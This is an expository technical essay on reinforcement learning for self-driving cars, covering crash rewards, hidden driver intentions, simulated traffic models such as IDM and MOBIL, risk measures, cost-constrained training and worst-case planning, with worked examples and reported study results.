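Researchers don't agree on what a better reward would look like. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that can vary with severity, plus a continuous term for risky driving, such as one based on the time to collision. Li and colleagues tried versions of both. Varying the penalty by type of violation led to cars driving off the road. Adding a time-to-collision term sped up early learning but worsened the final result, possibly because the term covers only some kinds of danger and discourages the car from trying other solutions. Li and colleagues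 give no figures for these trials, which covered only a few scenarios, so Abouelazm and colleagues' recommendation could still be right in other scenarios.

The clearest change is that some researchers now handle crashes outside the reward. Li and colleagues settled on a reward that gives 1 point per metre and 30 for arriving, and deducts nothing for a crash. On its own, this reward would fail the parked-car test badly, but a separate limit on safety costs is meant to prevent crashes.

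That limit needs the same scrutiny as a penalty. They set it at 0.01 per episode, which they describe as nearly zero, and count each crash as 10, so the limit allows about one crash in 1,000 episodes. Even if every episode covered a kilometre, the car could crash 800 times as often as the average US driver and still meet the limit.

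## Other drivers and the limits of training against simulated ones

Even with the right crash penalty, a car has to predict what other drivers will do. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) mentions a Google self-driving car that hit a bus during a lane change because of a wrong assumption about how the bus would behave.

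### One observation, two right answers

A car is waiting to enter a roundabout. Another car, already on the roundabout, is 15 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second. Its driver will either take an exit before the entry or reach the entry in less than two seconds. Leurent's table of positions, speeds and headings is the same in both cases, but the waiting car should enter only if the other car is going to exit.

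Suppose 70% of drivers in this position take the exit. The reward for entering is 1 if the other driver exits and −1,000 if not, because the cars crash. The reward for waiting is 0. Entering then has an expected reward of $0.7-0.3\times 1{,}000=-299.3$, so a policy based only on the table should always wait. A policy that also had the driver's intention as an input could safely enter 70% of the time. More training can't supply that information, because it isn't in the table. The table also doesn't include whether the driver is looking at the road or would brake to let the car in.

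A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) includes these hidden facts in the state. As the survey by Li and colleagues defines it, the car receives an observation $o$ instead of the state itself, and the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state. The car can then keep a *belief* $b(s)$, which is a probability for every possible state, and update it after each action and observation using Bayes' rule:

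$$b'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}P(o\mid s'',a)\sum_s P(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ predicts how the scene will have changed. Multiplying by $P(o\mid s',a)$ gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 80% of drivers about to leave the roundabout have their indicator on, compared with 5% of those who carry on. Suppose also that 90% of those leaving and 2% of those carrying on slow down and move towards the exit. If the driver's intention stays the same and the two clues are independent given that intention, the belief changes as follows.

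| What the car has seen | Probability that the driver carries on | Expected reward for entering |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed only | 30% | −299.3 |
| Indicator on | 2.6% | −25.1 |
| Indicator on, then slowing and moving towards the exit | 0.06% | +0.4 |

The car should therefore wait for the second clue and then go. A planner that works with beliefs can account for both the information the car gains by waiting and the time it loses.

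This takes a lot of computation. Even two possible intentions allow infinitely many beliefs. If the car has five actions and can distinguish ten observations after each one, looking twelve decisions ahead means considering $50^{12}$ branches, or about $2.4\times10^{20}$. With eight neighbours and three possible intentions for each, the planner must also track 6,561 combinations. Practical planners can examine only a small sample of the branches. Someone also has to supply probabilities like the 80% and 5% for the indicator, and if they are wrong, the car can become confident in the wrong intention.

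Giving the network a memory takes less computation than calculating a belief explicitly. A recurrent network carries information from one decision to the next, so it can learn to respond to an indicator that was flashing a second earlier. Its training still has to include drivers with different intentions, or it won't learn what such clues mean.

### What the policy gradient does and doesn't need

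Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort learning algorithms by how much they depend on the Markov assumption. Methods that estimate $V$ or $Q$ depend on it, as do methods that learn the transition probabilities. Q-learning, for example, uses $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ to estimate the value of everything that happens after the car reaches $s'$. This works if $s'$ contains everything relevant. But the waiting car can reach the same $s'$ whether or not it has detected an indicator, and the update assigns both histories the same value.

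A policy-gradient method can use the return from the episode that actually happened instead. The probability of the whole episode $\bar s$ is

$$P_\theta(\bar s)=P(s_1)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t)$$

Here the other drivers' behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the other drivers don't contain the policy's weights $\theta$, so they disappear when the program differentiates:

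$$\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\bar s)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Multiplying this by the return gives the usual gradient estimate, which is correct on average even if the other drivers have memories, moods and destinations that the car can't see.

However, a correct gradient doesn't provide information about the driver's intention at the roundabout. A policy whose only input is the current table must treat both cases alike, and the gradient leads it towards always waiting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't claim that their network can represent the optimal policy, and they note that a recurrent network could also use earlier observations. A deep Q-network can take past observations as input too, so their argument is stronger against value-based methods without memory than against such methods in general.

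The gradient is also correct only for the drivers in the training episodes. If those drivers always brake for the car, training with an accurate gradient produces a policy that cuts in front of them. The method also needs new episodes from the current policy every time the weights change, so developers must decide where that policy should drive.

### Why the car can't practise on the road

Learning by trial and error requires the car to try actions that may turn out badly. If it makes one decision a second and picks 5% of its actions at random, it does something random every 20 seconds on average, near road users who haven't agreed to take part. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* that learning with real people is expensive, safety-critical and often ethically constrained, so large-scale data collection isn't feasible. The amount of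 practice needed is also an obstacle. The policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second, which is more than 300 years of driving.

*Offline reinforcement learning* learns from recorded driving instead, so nobody has to take new risks. The survey by Li and colleagues identifies distribution shift as its main difficulty. To improve on the recorded drivers, the new policy has to choose actions that they rarely took, and the value estimates for those actions are unreliable. A method that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. A car learning online would try that action, do badly and correct the estimate, but an offline method can't try it, so the error remains. Some methods therefore keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, which also limits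 how much it can improve.

The recordings are also misleading because they leave out information the drivers used. Suppose human drivers enter the roundabout only after seeing that the other car's front wheels have turned towards the exit. All their recorded entries then succeed. A program given only positions and speeds would rate entering as safe, although a car that entered without checking the wheels would crash 30% of the time. Copying the human drivers directly has the same problem. *CarPlanner* (2025) warns that imitation is particularly vulnerable to distribution shift and to causal confusion, where a network responds to something that accompanies the right action without being the reason for it.

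In simulation, a car can crash as often as training requires, but developers must also program or train the other drivers. CarPlanner predicts the surrounding traffic's movements from the initial scene and trains its policy against that prediction, so the traffic doesn't react to the car. A policy can't learn from such traffic that edging forward may persuade another driver to make room. Traffic that reacts too reliably can teach the policy to expect that other drivers will always make room.

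### IDM and MOBIL

Many simulators control their traffic with two sets of hand-written rules. The *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $d$ to the vehicle in front and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(d^*/d)^{2},\qquad d^*=d_0+vT+v\,\Delta v\,/\,(2\sqrt{ab})$$

On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed $v_0$, and $\delta$ controls how sharply the acceleration decreases as it approaches that speed. The desired gap $d^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $d_0$, the distance covered in time $T$, and an extra distance if the car is closing on the one in front. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strength of acceleration and braking. When the real gap is much smaller than $d^*$, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

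MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", decides when to change lane. It first checks that the new follower, the car that would end up behind, wouldn't have to brake harder than a limit $b_{\text{safe}}$. It then adds up the changes in acceleration:

$$\tilde a_c-a_c+p\left(\tilde a_n-a_n+\tilde a_o-a_o\right)\ge\Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscripts stand for the car itself ($c$), its new follower ($n$) and its old follower ($o$), and a tilde marks acceleration after the lane change. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much weight the followers' gains and losses get. Suppose the car would gain 1 metre per second squared of acceleration, the new follower would lose 1.5, the old follower would gain 0.3, and the threshold is 0.2. With $p=0.5$ the weighted total is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the car changes lane. With $p=1$ the total is −0.2, so it stays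 in its lane.

*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says this combination produces realistic interactions, because cars keep sensible gaps and weigh their own benefit against other drivers'. Distelzweig and colleagues describe IDM traffic as predictable, cooperative and uniform. In their realism tests, recorded human driving scored 0.80, a learned model called SMART that imitates human drivers 0.74, IDM 0.67 and random movement 0.41.

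The predictability matters because a policy can learn to rely on it. Suppose an IDM car with the settings that Distelzweig and colleagues use ($v_0=15$, $d_0=1$, $T=1.5$, $a=1$, $b=2$, $\delta=4$) is travelling at 12 metres per second when the ego vehicle cuts in 6 metres ahead at 7 metres per second. The desired gap jumps to about 40 metres, and the formula gives a deceleration of about 44 metres per second squared, far more than tyres can manage. The simulated car brakes immediately and as hard as the simulator allows. With a limit of 6 metres per second squared, the car slows to the ego vehicle's speed after closing about 2 metres of the gap. A human driver who takes one second to react closes 5 metres before braking and, braking equally hard, needs another 2 metres to match speed, so the cars collide.

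A policy trained in IDM traffic could make this move thousands of times without a crash. A larger crash penalty or more episodes wouldn't discourage the move, because the penalty would never apply. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that policies can exploit IDM in this general way, although they didn't test a policy trained against IDM.

Rule-based traffic also contains little hidden information. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) notes that highway-env's rule-based drivers are deterministic, though users can adjust their settings to produce, for example, a driver who tailgates. If all the drivers have the same settings, their positions and speeds largely determine what they do next. The simulated traffic then nearly satisfies the Markov assumption, so the policy gets little practice in dealing with hidden intentions.

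### What happens when the drivers change

Distelzweig and colleagues tested how well a learned planner copes with unfamiliar traffic. They trained it with PPO in scenes where copies of the same policy controlled the other vehicles, known as self-play. They then kept the planner fixed and changed the drivers around it. They ran the tests on 1,000 scenes chosen for being highly interactive and 1,000 chosen at random, all from Waymo's recorded traffic. Each scene lasted at most about nine seconds. The table shows how often the planner caused a collision.

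| Surrounding traffic | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the planner | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Recorded vehicles that don't react | 21.2% | 9.5% |

Switching to traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) raised the collision rate in interactive scenes eightfold. With nine-second scenes, a 4% collision rate is roughly one collision every four minutes. The planner has a memory, so in principle it could have detected that these drivers behaved differently, but it had trained only with copies of itself.

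The learned planner's 21.2% collision rate probably overstates the danger, because a recorded car keeps to its original path even if the planner pulls out in front of it, where many human drivers would brake. A rule-based planner called PDM caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same scenes, but it reached its goal in only 21.2% of them, compared with 63.7% for the learned planner. The learned planner therefore caused about seven times as many collisions per scene, but a little over twice as many per completed trip.

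The learned planner caused collisions in 5.9% of interactive scenes when the other vehicles drove cautiously, and in 0.9% when they drove aggressively. This is probably because it had learned to drive as if other vehicles would keep moving, as its own copies did.

The collision rate in IDM traffic did not improve steadily over the 100 billion training steps. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a version with a more detailed reward, in which the fixed part of the collision penalty was six times larger, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic was even wider. This suggests that the problem lies more in the training traffic than in the size of the collision penalty.

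*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a better result on a narrower task. Its merging policy had no collisions in 500 test scenarios, whether the other vehicles used the same policy or IDM. By the rule of three, this shows only that the collision rate is below about 0.6%. It is still evidence that a policy can transfer to a different driver model when the task is a single merge and the other drivers react to the car.

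Denser traffic and harsher conditions can also make driving policies less safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), an ordinary reinforcement learning policy kept its speed up as traffic got denser, but its safety fell more than that of any other method. The paper's method, designed for safety, had no collisions in normal multi-lane traffic but a collision rate of 13.4% under harsher conditions.

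### Which drivers to train against

One response to these failures might be to train against the most realistic drivers available. Jiang and colleagues tested this idea by training eight sets of highway policies, each against a different driver model, and running every policy in traffic simulated by each of the eight models. Three of the models were rule-based, three were neural networks trained on recordings of German motorways, and two accelerated and steered at random.

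Policies trained in IDM traffic averaged a reward of 26.9 when tested in it. Policies trained against each of the other five driver models (two rule-based, three neural networks) earned more in the same test, so matching the training traffic to the test traffic wasn't the best strategy. Policies trained against rule-based drivers generally did worse among neural-network drivers than policies trained against neural-network drivers did among rule-based ones.

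Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult drivers provide better practice if their behaviour has some structure. Policies trained against random drivers did poorly. But the neural-network drivers crashed unrealistically often. Between 45% and 63% of them crashed, compared with 0.06% of IDM drivers. The neural-network driver that crashed most often also matched human driving best on an average of four measures, including speed and distance to the car in front. A driver model can therefore match the statistics of ordinary driving and still crash often.

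The results give the trained policies' rewards but not their crash rates, so they don't show which training traffic produces the safest policy. Poor performance among simulated drivers who crash half the time is also weak evidence of how a policy would cope with human drivers. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of training drivers matters than that any of these driver models is the right choice.

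Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made the training traffic difficult. They first trained a policy with PPO among rule-based drivers in highway-env, then trained an opponent to make the policy's car (the ego vehicle) crash. The opponent earned 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashed and 0.5 if both crashed, and it lost 1 point if only the opponent crashed. The original policy earned less reward against this opponent, and a new policy trained against it did better. They give no crash rates either.

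### Attention to other vehicles

Leurent worked on how the policy represents the traffic around it. A standard network reads the table of vehicles row by row, so it has to learn separately what a closing van means in the third row and in the seventh. Leurent's policy uses *attention*, which compares the ego vehicle with each of its neighbours using the same learned weights. In the standard form of attention, the network computes a vector $q$ for the ego vehicle and two vectors, $k_i$ and $v_i$, for each vehicle $i$. It then combines them as

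$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors $q$ and $k_i$. A van that is closing the gap can receive a large weight $w_i$, and a lorry far behind can receive almost none. The calculation works for any number of vehicles, and their order in the table makes no difference.

Leurent aimed to improve predictions by accounting for how vehicles affect one another. Jiang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this helps. Their attention-based driver model crashed in 44.6% of cases and left the road in 5.0%, while a plain network crashed in 63.1% and left the road in 75.4%. The attention-based model also used information about how the scene had changed over time, so attention may not explain the whole difference. These rates are also for simulated drivers, not for a planner like Leurent's.

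Leurent presents attention as a way to reduce uncertainty, but reducing uncertainty only postpones the choice between safety and efficiency. At the roundabout, attention can pick out the one car that matters, but a policy that receives only that car's current position, speed and heading still can't determine whether the driver is about to leave.

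## Risk measures, cost limits and worst-case planning

When a self-driving car can't predict what another driver will do, its planner can choose the action with the highest average return. It could also avoid actions whose results vary widely, keep the expected number of crashes below a limit, or prepare for the worst thing the other driver might plausibly do.

Suppose the car is on the slip road and the van is closing on the gap behind the lorry. The car can force its way in, which works 99.9% of the time and otherwise ends in a crash. It can indicate and wait for the van driver to make room, which happens half the time, and otherwise stop at the end of the slip road. Or it can stop without trying to merge. The reward is 1 for a completed merge, −10 for a crash and 0 for stopping.

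| | Force in | Wait for room | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Average return | 0.989 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance of the return | 0.121 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% of returns | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of returns | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With such a small crash penalty, a planner that maximises the average return forces its way in.

### Variance penalties and conditional value-at-risk

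A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return $G$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G]-\alpha\operatorname{Var}[G]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much average return the planner gives up for consistency, and Leurent notes that people often tune it by hand. In the merge-or-wait example, where both choices average zero, any $\alpha$ above zero makes the car wait.

Penalising variance fails on the slip road because variance measures how spread out the results are, whether they are better or worse than expected. Waiting for room never causes a crash, but it has twice the variance of forcing in, because the car sometimes merges and sometimes doesn't. Forcing in therefore scores higher whatever the value of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10, stopping scores 0, forcing in −0.22 and waiting for room −2, so the planner rates the sensible choice worst.

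A crash penalty of 100 solves the problem in this example, since any $\alpha$ between about 0.04 and 2 then makes the car wait for room. But the engineer now has to set both the penalty and $\alpha$ correctly, and the correct range for one depends on the other.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) looks only at bad results. It is the average return over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\varepsilon(G)=\max_z\left\{z-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-G,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

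The best $z$ is the return that separates the worst share of outcomes from the rest, and the second term subtracts that share's average shortfall below $z$. For forcing in, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best $z$ is 1. A crash returns 11 less than that, so the CVaR is $1-100\times0.001\times11=-0.1$.

A planner that maximises CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes forces its way in, because crashes make up only a fiftieth of those episodes, but one that uses the worst 1% does not. As long as crashes are rarer than $\varepsilon$, the fraction of episodes in the tail, CVaR multiplies the loss from each crash by $1/\varepsilon$, which has much the same effect as a larger crash penalty. If crashes happen once in a million merges, the worst 1% consists almost entirely of merges without a crash. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ to one in a million would restore the emphasis on crashes, but the tail would then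 contain only about 100 of every 100 million episodes.

CVaR also depends only on outcomes in the tail. Waiting for room and stopping both have a CVaR of 0, although waiting for room completes half the merges. Designers can avoid such ties by combining CVaR with the average return.

Li and colleagues, who set a separate limit on crashes instead of deducting points for them, also estimate CVaR. Their networks predict the distribution of future costs as a set of evenly spaced quantiles, and averaging the highest few gives the CVaR. With 25 quantiles, the highest is at the 98th percentile, so an event with a probability of one in 1,000 doesn't affect the estimate. The estimate therefore becomes useful only once the car is in a situation where a crash is fairly likely.

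### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps crashes out of the reward. Each step has a separate cost $C_t$, and the policy must keep the expected total at or below a limit $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tC_t\right]\le\beta$$

Leurent prefers a cost limit to adding weighted rewards and penalties because a carmaker that chooses weights can't directly control how much risk the resulting policy takes. With a cost limit, the carmaker sets the maximum risk, and training finds the fastest policy that stays within it.

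The usual training method uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$. Let $J_r$ be the expected reward and $J_c$ the expected cost. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\beta\big)$$

The program alternates between improving the policy, with $\lambda$ acting as a crash penalty, and adjusting $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-\beta)\big)$$

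The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly $\lambda$ changes. The penalty rises when the policy goes over the limit and falls when the policy stays under it.

Suppose the limit on the slip road is one crash in 10,000 merges and each crash has a cost of 1. The reward no longer includes a crash penalty, and $\eta$ is 10,000. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the car forces its way in and crashes once in 1,000 merges. Each update then raises $\lambda$ by $10{,}000\times(0.001-0.0001)=9$. Forcing in scores $0.999-0.001\lambda$ and waiting for room scores 0.5, so the car switches to waiting once $\lambda$ passes 499, after 56 updates.

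A car that waits never crashes, so $\lambda$ now falls by 1 at each update. Once $\lambda$ drops below 499, which happens soon, the car forces its way in again, and this adds 9 to $\lambda$. The policy keeps switching between the two, with the car forcing its way in about once every ten rounds. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* that training with a multiplier is prone to large oscillations of this general kind.

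The example also assumes that the program has the exact crash rate. In practice it has to estimate the rate from batches of merges, most of which contain no crash, so learning from rare crashes is still difficult with a cost limit, and part of that difficulty now lies in choosing $\lambda$.

The best policy under this limit is to force in on a random tenth of merges and wait for room on the rest. This averages exactly one crash in 10,000 and earns about 0.55, slightly more than always waiting. Leurent gives a similar example, in which a risky action earns 10 at a cost of 1, a safe action earns nothing and costs nothing, and the limit is 0.5. The best policy there is to choose between the two actions by tossing a coin. The limit allows random policies like these, though a carmaker would probably struggle to defend a car that picks at random which van drivers to endanger.

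### What an average can hide

An average over all episodes can also hide a dangerous type of scene. Suppose 99% of merges are easy and the car never crashes in them. In the other 1%, a van is approaching fast and the car crashes one time in 100. The overall rate is $0.99\times0+0.01\times0.01=0.0001$, so the car meets a limit of one crash in 10,000 merges. But the drivers of those vans face a risk 100 times the limit.

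A limit on the average number of crashes across all scenes favours policies that concentrate the permitted crashes where taking a risk earns the most reward. If waiting causes especially long delays in heavy traffic, the policy can take its risks in heavy traffic and drive very carefully elsewhere.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object that limiting expected cost still leaves the car too likely to enter an unsafe state. They keep the overall limit and add a condition on every short stretch of driving. Rules based on speed, time to collision and heading divide states into safe and unsafe ones. A second network then looks at the next $n$ states and produces a number that should be positive if any of them is unsafe. Each condition has its own multiplier:

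$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda_{\text{long}}\,(J_c(\pi)-\beta)-\lambda_{\text{short}}\,B(\tau^n)$$

Here $B(\tau^n)$ is the network's output for the short stretch $\tau^n$. In the merge example, the overall limit would allow the policy to crash into one fast van in 100, but the short-term condition would penalise the approach to each van.

This deals with the averaging problem more directly than lowering $\beta$ would. However, the short-term condition is still enforced through a penalty during training, so the car can break it. The checking network can also classify a dangerous approach as safe.

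### Risk as an adjustable input

An engineer normally has to set the cost limit before training. If the resulting policy is too timid or too aggressive, the engineer has to change the limit and train again. Leurent instead trains one policy for a range of limits, so someone can adjust the permitted risk while the car is driving.

The policy in *budgeted reinforcement learning* takes the current state and a budget $\beta$, and outputs an action and the budget that remains for the rest of the episode. The network estimates the future reward and cost of each such pair. The planner then discards any pair with a higher estimated cost than another but no higher estimated reward, and finds the best combination of the others within the budget.

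Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle on a two-way road, and the cost is the share of time it spends in the oncoming lane.

| Choice | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 5 |
| Overtake and return promptly | 0.3 | 8 |
| Stay in the oncoming lane | 0.9 | 10 |

With a budget of 0.2, the car overtakes with probability $0.2/0.3$, or two thirds, and otherwise stays behind, for an average cost of 0.2 and an average reward of 7. With a budget of 0.3, it always overtakes and returns promptly.

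The program has to experience both cautious and risky driving to learn these estimates, so Leurent picks a random budget for each training episode. He tested this in a small maze with a risky, high-reward corridor and a safe, low-reward one. Ordinary exploration, which aims for reward, collected almost all its data from the risky corridor. Exploration with random budgets covered both corridors and led to better policies over the whole range of budgets.

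The driving experiment used 15-second episodes on a two-way road with two to six other vehicles, and the reward was proportional to speed. Leurent compared the budgeted policy with ordinary policies, each trained with a different fixed penalty for using the oncoming lane. One budgeted training run replaced ten ordinary ones and performed almost as well.

With a budget of 1, the car moved straight into the oncoming lane and drove as fast as possible, swerving to avoid traffic. With a budget of 0.2, it sometimes overtook but quickly returned to its lane. With a budget of 0, it stayed in its lane at low speed, according to Leurent, but its measured average cost was about 0.1, or roughly 1.5 seconds of a 15-second episode in the oncoming lane. He attributes the overrun to the network underestimating the cost, possibly because it learns from samples and has to approximate.

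That is a serious error for a system meant to control risk, since a budget of 0 should mean never crossing the line. Leurent also proves that the method's central update can increase the error between estimates instead of reducing it, so the method isn't guaranteed to converge, although it did in his experiments.

Because crashes are rare, the experiment instead counts time in the oncoming lane, which produces data in nearly every episode. But this is only a rough measure of danger, since two seconds there count the same on an empty road as in front of a lorry. A budget of 0.2 is a clear limit on time in the oncoming lane, but it can't be used to work out how often the car will crash.

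### Crash counts from recent studies

Li and colleagues compared five methods that limit expected cost. They trained each car for 512,000 steps in a simulator, then tested it in 2,000 episodes with random starting conditions. The scenarios were overtaking on a two-lane motorway, turning left at a junction without traffic lights, and doing the same at a T-junction. The table shows how many episodes ended in a collision.

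| Method | Overtaking | Junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 331 | 183 | 195 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| CAL, which estimates costs cautiously | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| ORAC, which explores towards low costs | 97 | 18 | 28 |
| COX-Q, their own method | 99 | 12 | 21 |

COX-Q changes how the car explores. If moving towards a higher reward would also raise the cost, the car tries a direction that it estimates would improve both. COX-Q and ORAC had similar collision counts. ORAC, which ran out of time in 887 overtaking episodes, also did so in 86 episodes at the T-junction, compared with five for COX-Q.

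The differences between the best methods are small. At the junction, 12 collisions in 2,000 episodes is a rate of 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 1%. ORAC's 18 collisions are consistent with the same underlying rate. PPO's poor results are clearly not due to chance in the tests, but PPO learns only from fresh data, so it is at a disadvantage when every method gets the same number of steps. Each method also had only one training run.

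None of the methods met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. While overtaking, COX-Q collided 99 times and left the road four times. At a cost of 10 each, that averages about 0.5 per episode before discounting, or 50 times the limit. Even at the junction, where it did best, its average cost was about seven times the limit. Li and colleagues expected costs to stay above the limit during training and set it near zero to push them as low as possible. When costs stay above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising, so the limit works more like a growing penalty than a boundary.

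The overtaking task may also be unusually hard, because the simulator's other cars change lane instantly without indicating, so the learning car sometimes has no warning. But one collision in about 170 junction episodes is still far from safe enough for the road. Even if every episode had covered a full kilometre, which is generous for a turn at a junction, the car would have crashed over 4,000 times as often per kilometre as the average US driver.

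These limits also offer no protection during training. COX-Q's cars collided or left the road 1,665 times while learning to overtake, 1,123 times at the junction and 1,794 times at the T-junction.

Li and Okhrin tested whether a stricter limit on predicted risk makes a car safer. They trained cars with three limits, and the table shows the risk to other people in their 75 test scenarios (lower is better).

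| Training method | Limit of 1.0 | Limit of 0.75 | Limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.071 |
| Without extra replay of risky moments | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.165 |
| Without a memory of earlier observations | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.213 |

Only the full method got safer each time the limit got stricter. Both reduced versions had their highest risk at the strictest limit, and in training with a limit of 1.0, neither reliably stayed below it. Including a cost limit in the objective therefore doesn't ensure that the trained policy stays within it. The program also has to be trained on enough risky moments and retain enough information about what happened before them.

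Li and Okhrin also trained a policy that limited only the risk to its own car. At the strictest limit, the full version of this policy posed a risk of 0.099 to other people, compared with 0.398 for training on the reward alone. Avoiding collisions mostly protects both sides, so selfish and considerate driving conflicted less than one might expect.

Zhang and colleagues worked on the conflict between speed and safety during training. If the update that most improves reward makes safety worse, adding the update that most improves safety may not be enough to correct this. For example, let the reward update be $(3,0)$ and the safety update $(-1,1)$. Their sum is $(2,1)$, and its inner product with the safety update is −1, so the combined step still reduces safety. The method searches near that sum for the direction that maximises the smaller of the two improvements. In this example, $(0.6,2.4)$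 would improve both reward and safety by 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues trained cars at simulated intersections with six lanes and 600 to 1,200 vehicles an hour. During training, cars using the new method collided less often and arrived more often than cars using the standard algorithm it extends. They describe the result as "near-zero safety constraint violations".

The study formally limits the expected cost to zero, but the cost includes a smooth term for following distance. At 10 metres per second, a car 10 metres ahead adds about 0.18 to the cost at each step. No policy could keep the total at exactly zero in traffic, so "violations" presumably means something more serious than a positive cost. Unusually, the study deducts 400 points for leaving the permitted area but only 100 for a collision.

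What a "near-zero" crash rate means depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, 100 drives without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 3%, and 2,000 show that it is below about 0.15%. Showing that a system matches the average US driver would take about 6 million crash-free drives of 400 metres. A few thousand test episodes are enough to distinguish a method that crashes in 10% of episodes from one that crashes in 1%, but not to show whether either is safe enough for a road.

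We also don't know how much of the improvement comes from the separate cost limit. All five methods that Li and colleagues compared had one, so we can't tell from their results whether it works better than an ordinary crash penalty. When Li and Okhrin subtracted the same cost from the reward instead of limiting it, the risk to other people was 0.158. With a limit but no extra replay of risky moments, the risk was slightly lower at the two looser settings and slightly higher at the strictest.

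### Planning for the worst driver

Worst-case planning replaces the single model of traffic with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible models and maximises the return under the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\right]$$

Suppose the van driver might slow down, hold speed or speed up.

| | Van slows | Van holds speed | Van speeds up | Worst case |
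|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead of the van | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Merge behind the van | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case planner merges behind the van. It would do so even if only one driver in a million sped up, because it doesn't use the probabilities of the three behaviours.

Leurent makes this practical by learning about each driver from observation. The planner starts with a model of how people follow lanes and adjust their speed, and estimates the model's unknown parameters for each neighbouring driver. It keeps a region that contains the true parameters with probability $1-\delta$, rather than a single best estimate. The region shrinks as the car observes more of that driver's behaviour.

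For each sequence of actions the car might take, the planner calculates the range of positions and speeds that every neighbour could reach. It scores each moment by the worst reward within those ranges and searches for the sequence with the highest total. If the driver model is right and the true settings are inside the region, the car's actual return can't be lower than the planned one, and the car won't collide if it follows a sequence with no collision anywhere in the ranges.

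At a junction, each driver's route is also uncertain. Leurent's planner has one model for each possible route and discards those that the driver's movements have ruled out. It scores each plan by its lowest total reward under any remaining route. It keeps the route fixed when calculating each total, since a real driver follows only one.

He tested the method at a simulated intersection. "Return" in the table is the total reward for an episode.

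| Planner | Crashes | Lowest return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows exactly how the others will drive | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Knows their routes and uses the best estimate of their driving | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Guesses their routes and uses the best estimate of their driving | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Worst-case planner | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Deep Q-network after 3,000 training episodes | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

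Neither the worst-case planner nor the planner that guessed the routes knew where the other drivers were going. The guessing planner committed to the most likely route and crashed in a third of the runs. The worst-case planner allowed for every remaining route, had no crashes and earned a higher average return. Its average of 7.1 was only slightly below the 7.3 earned by the planner that knew the routes.

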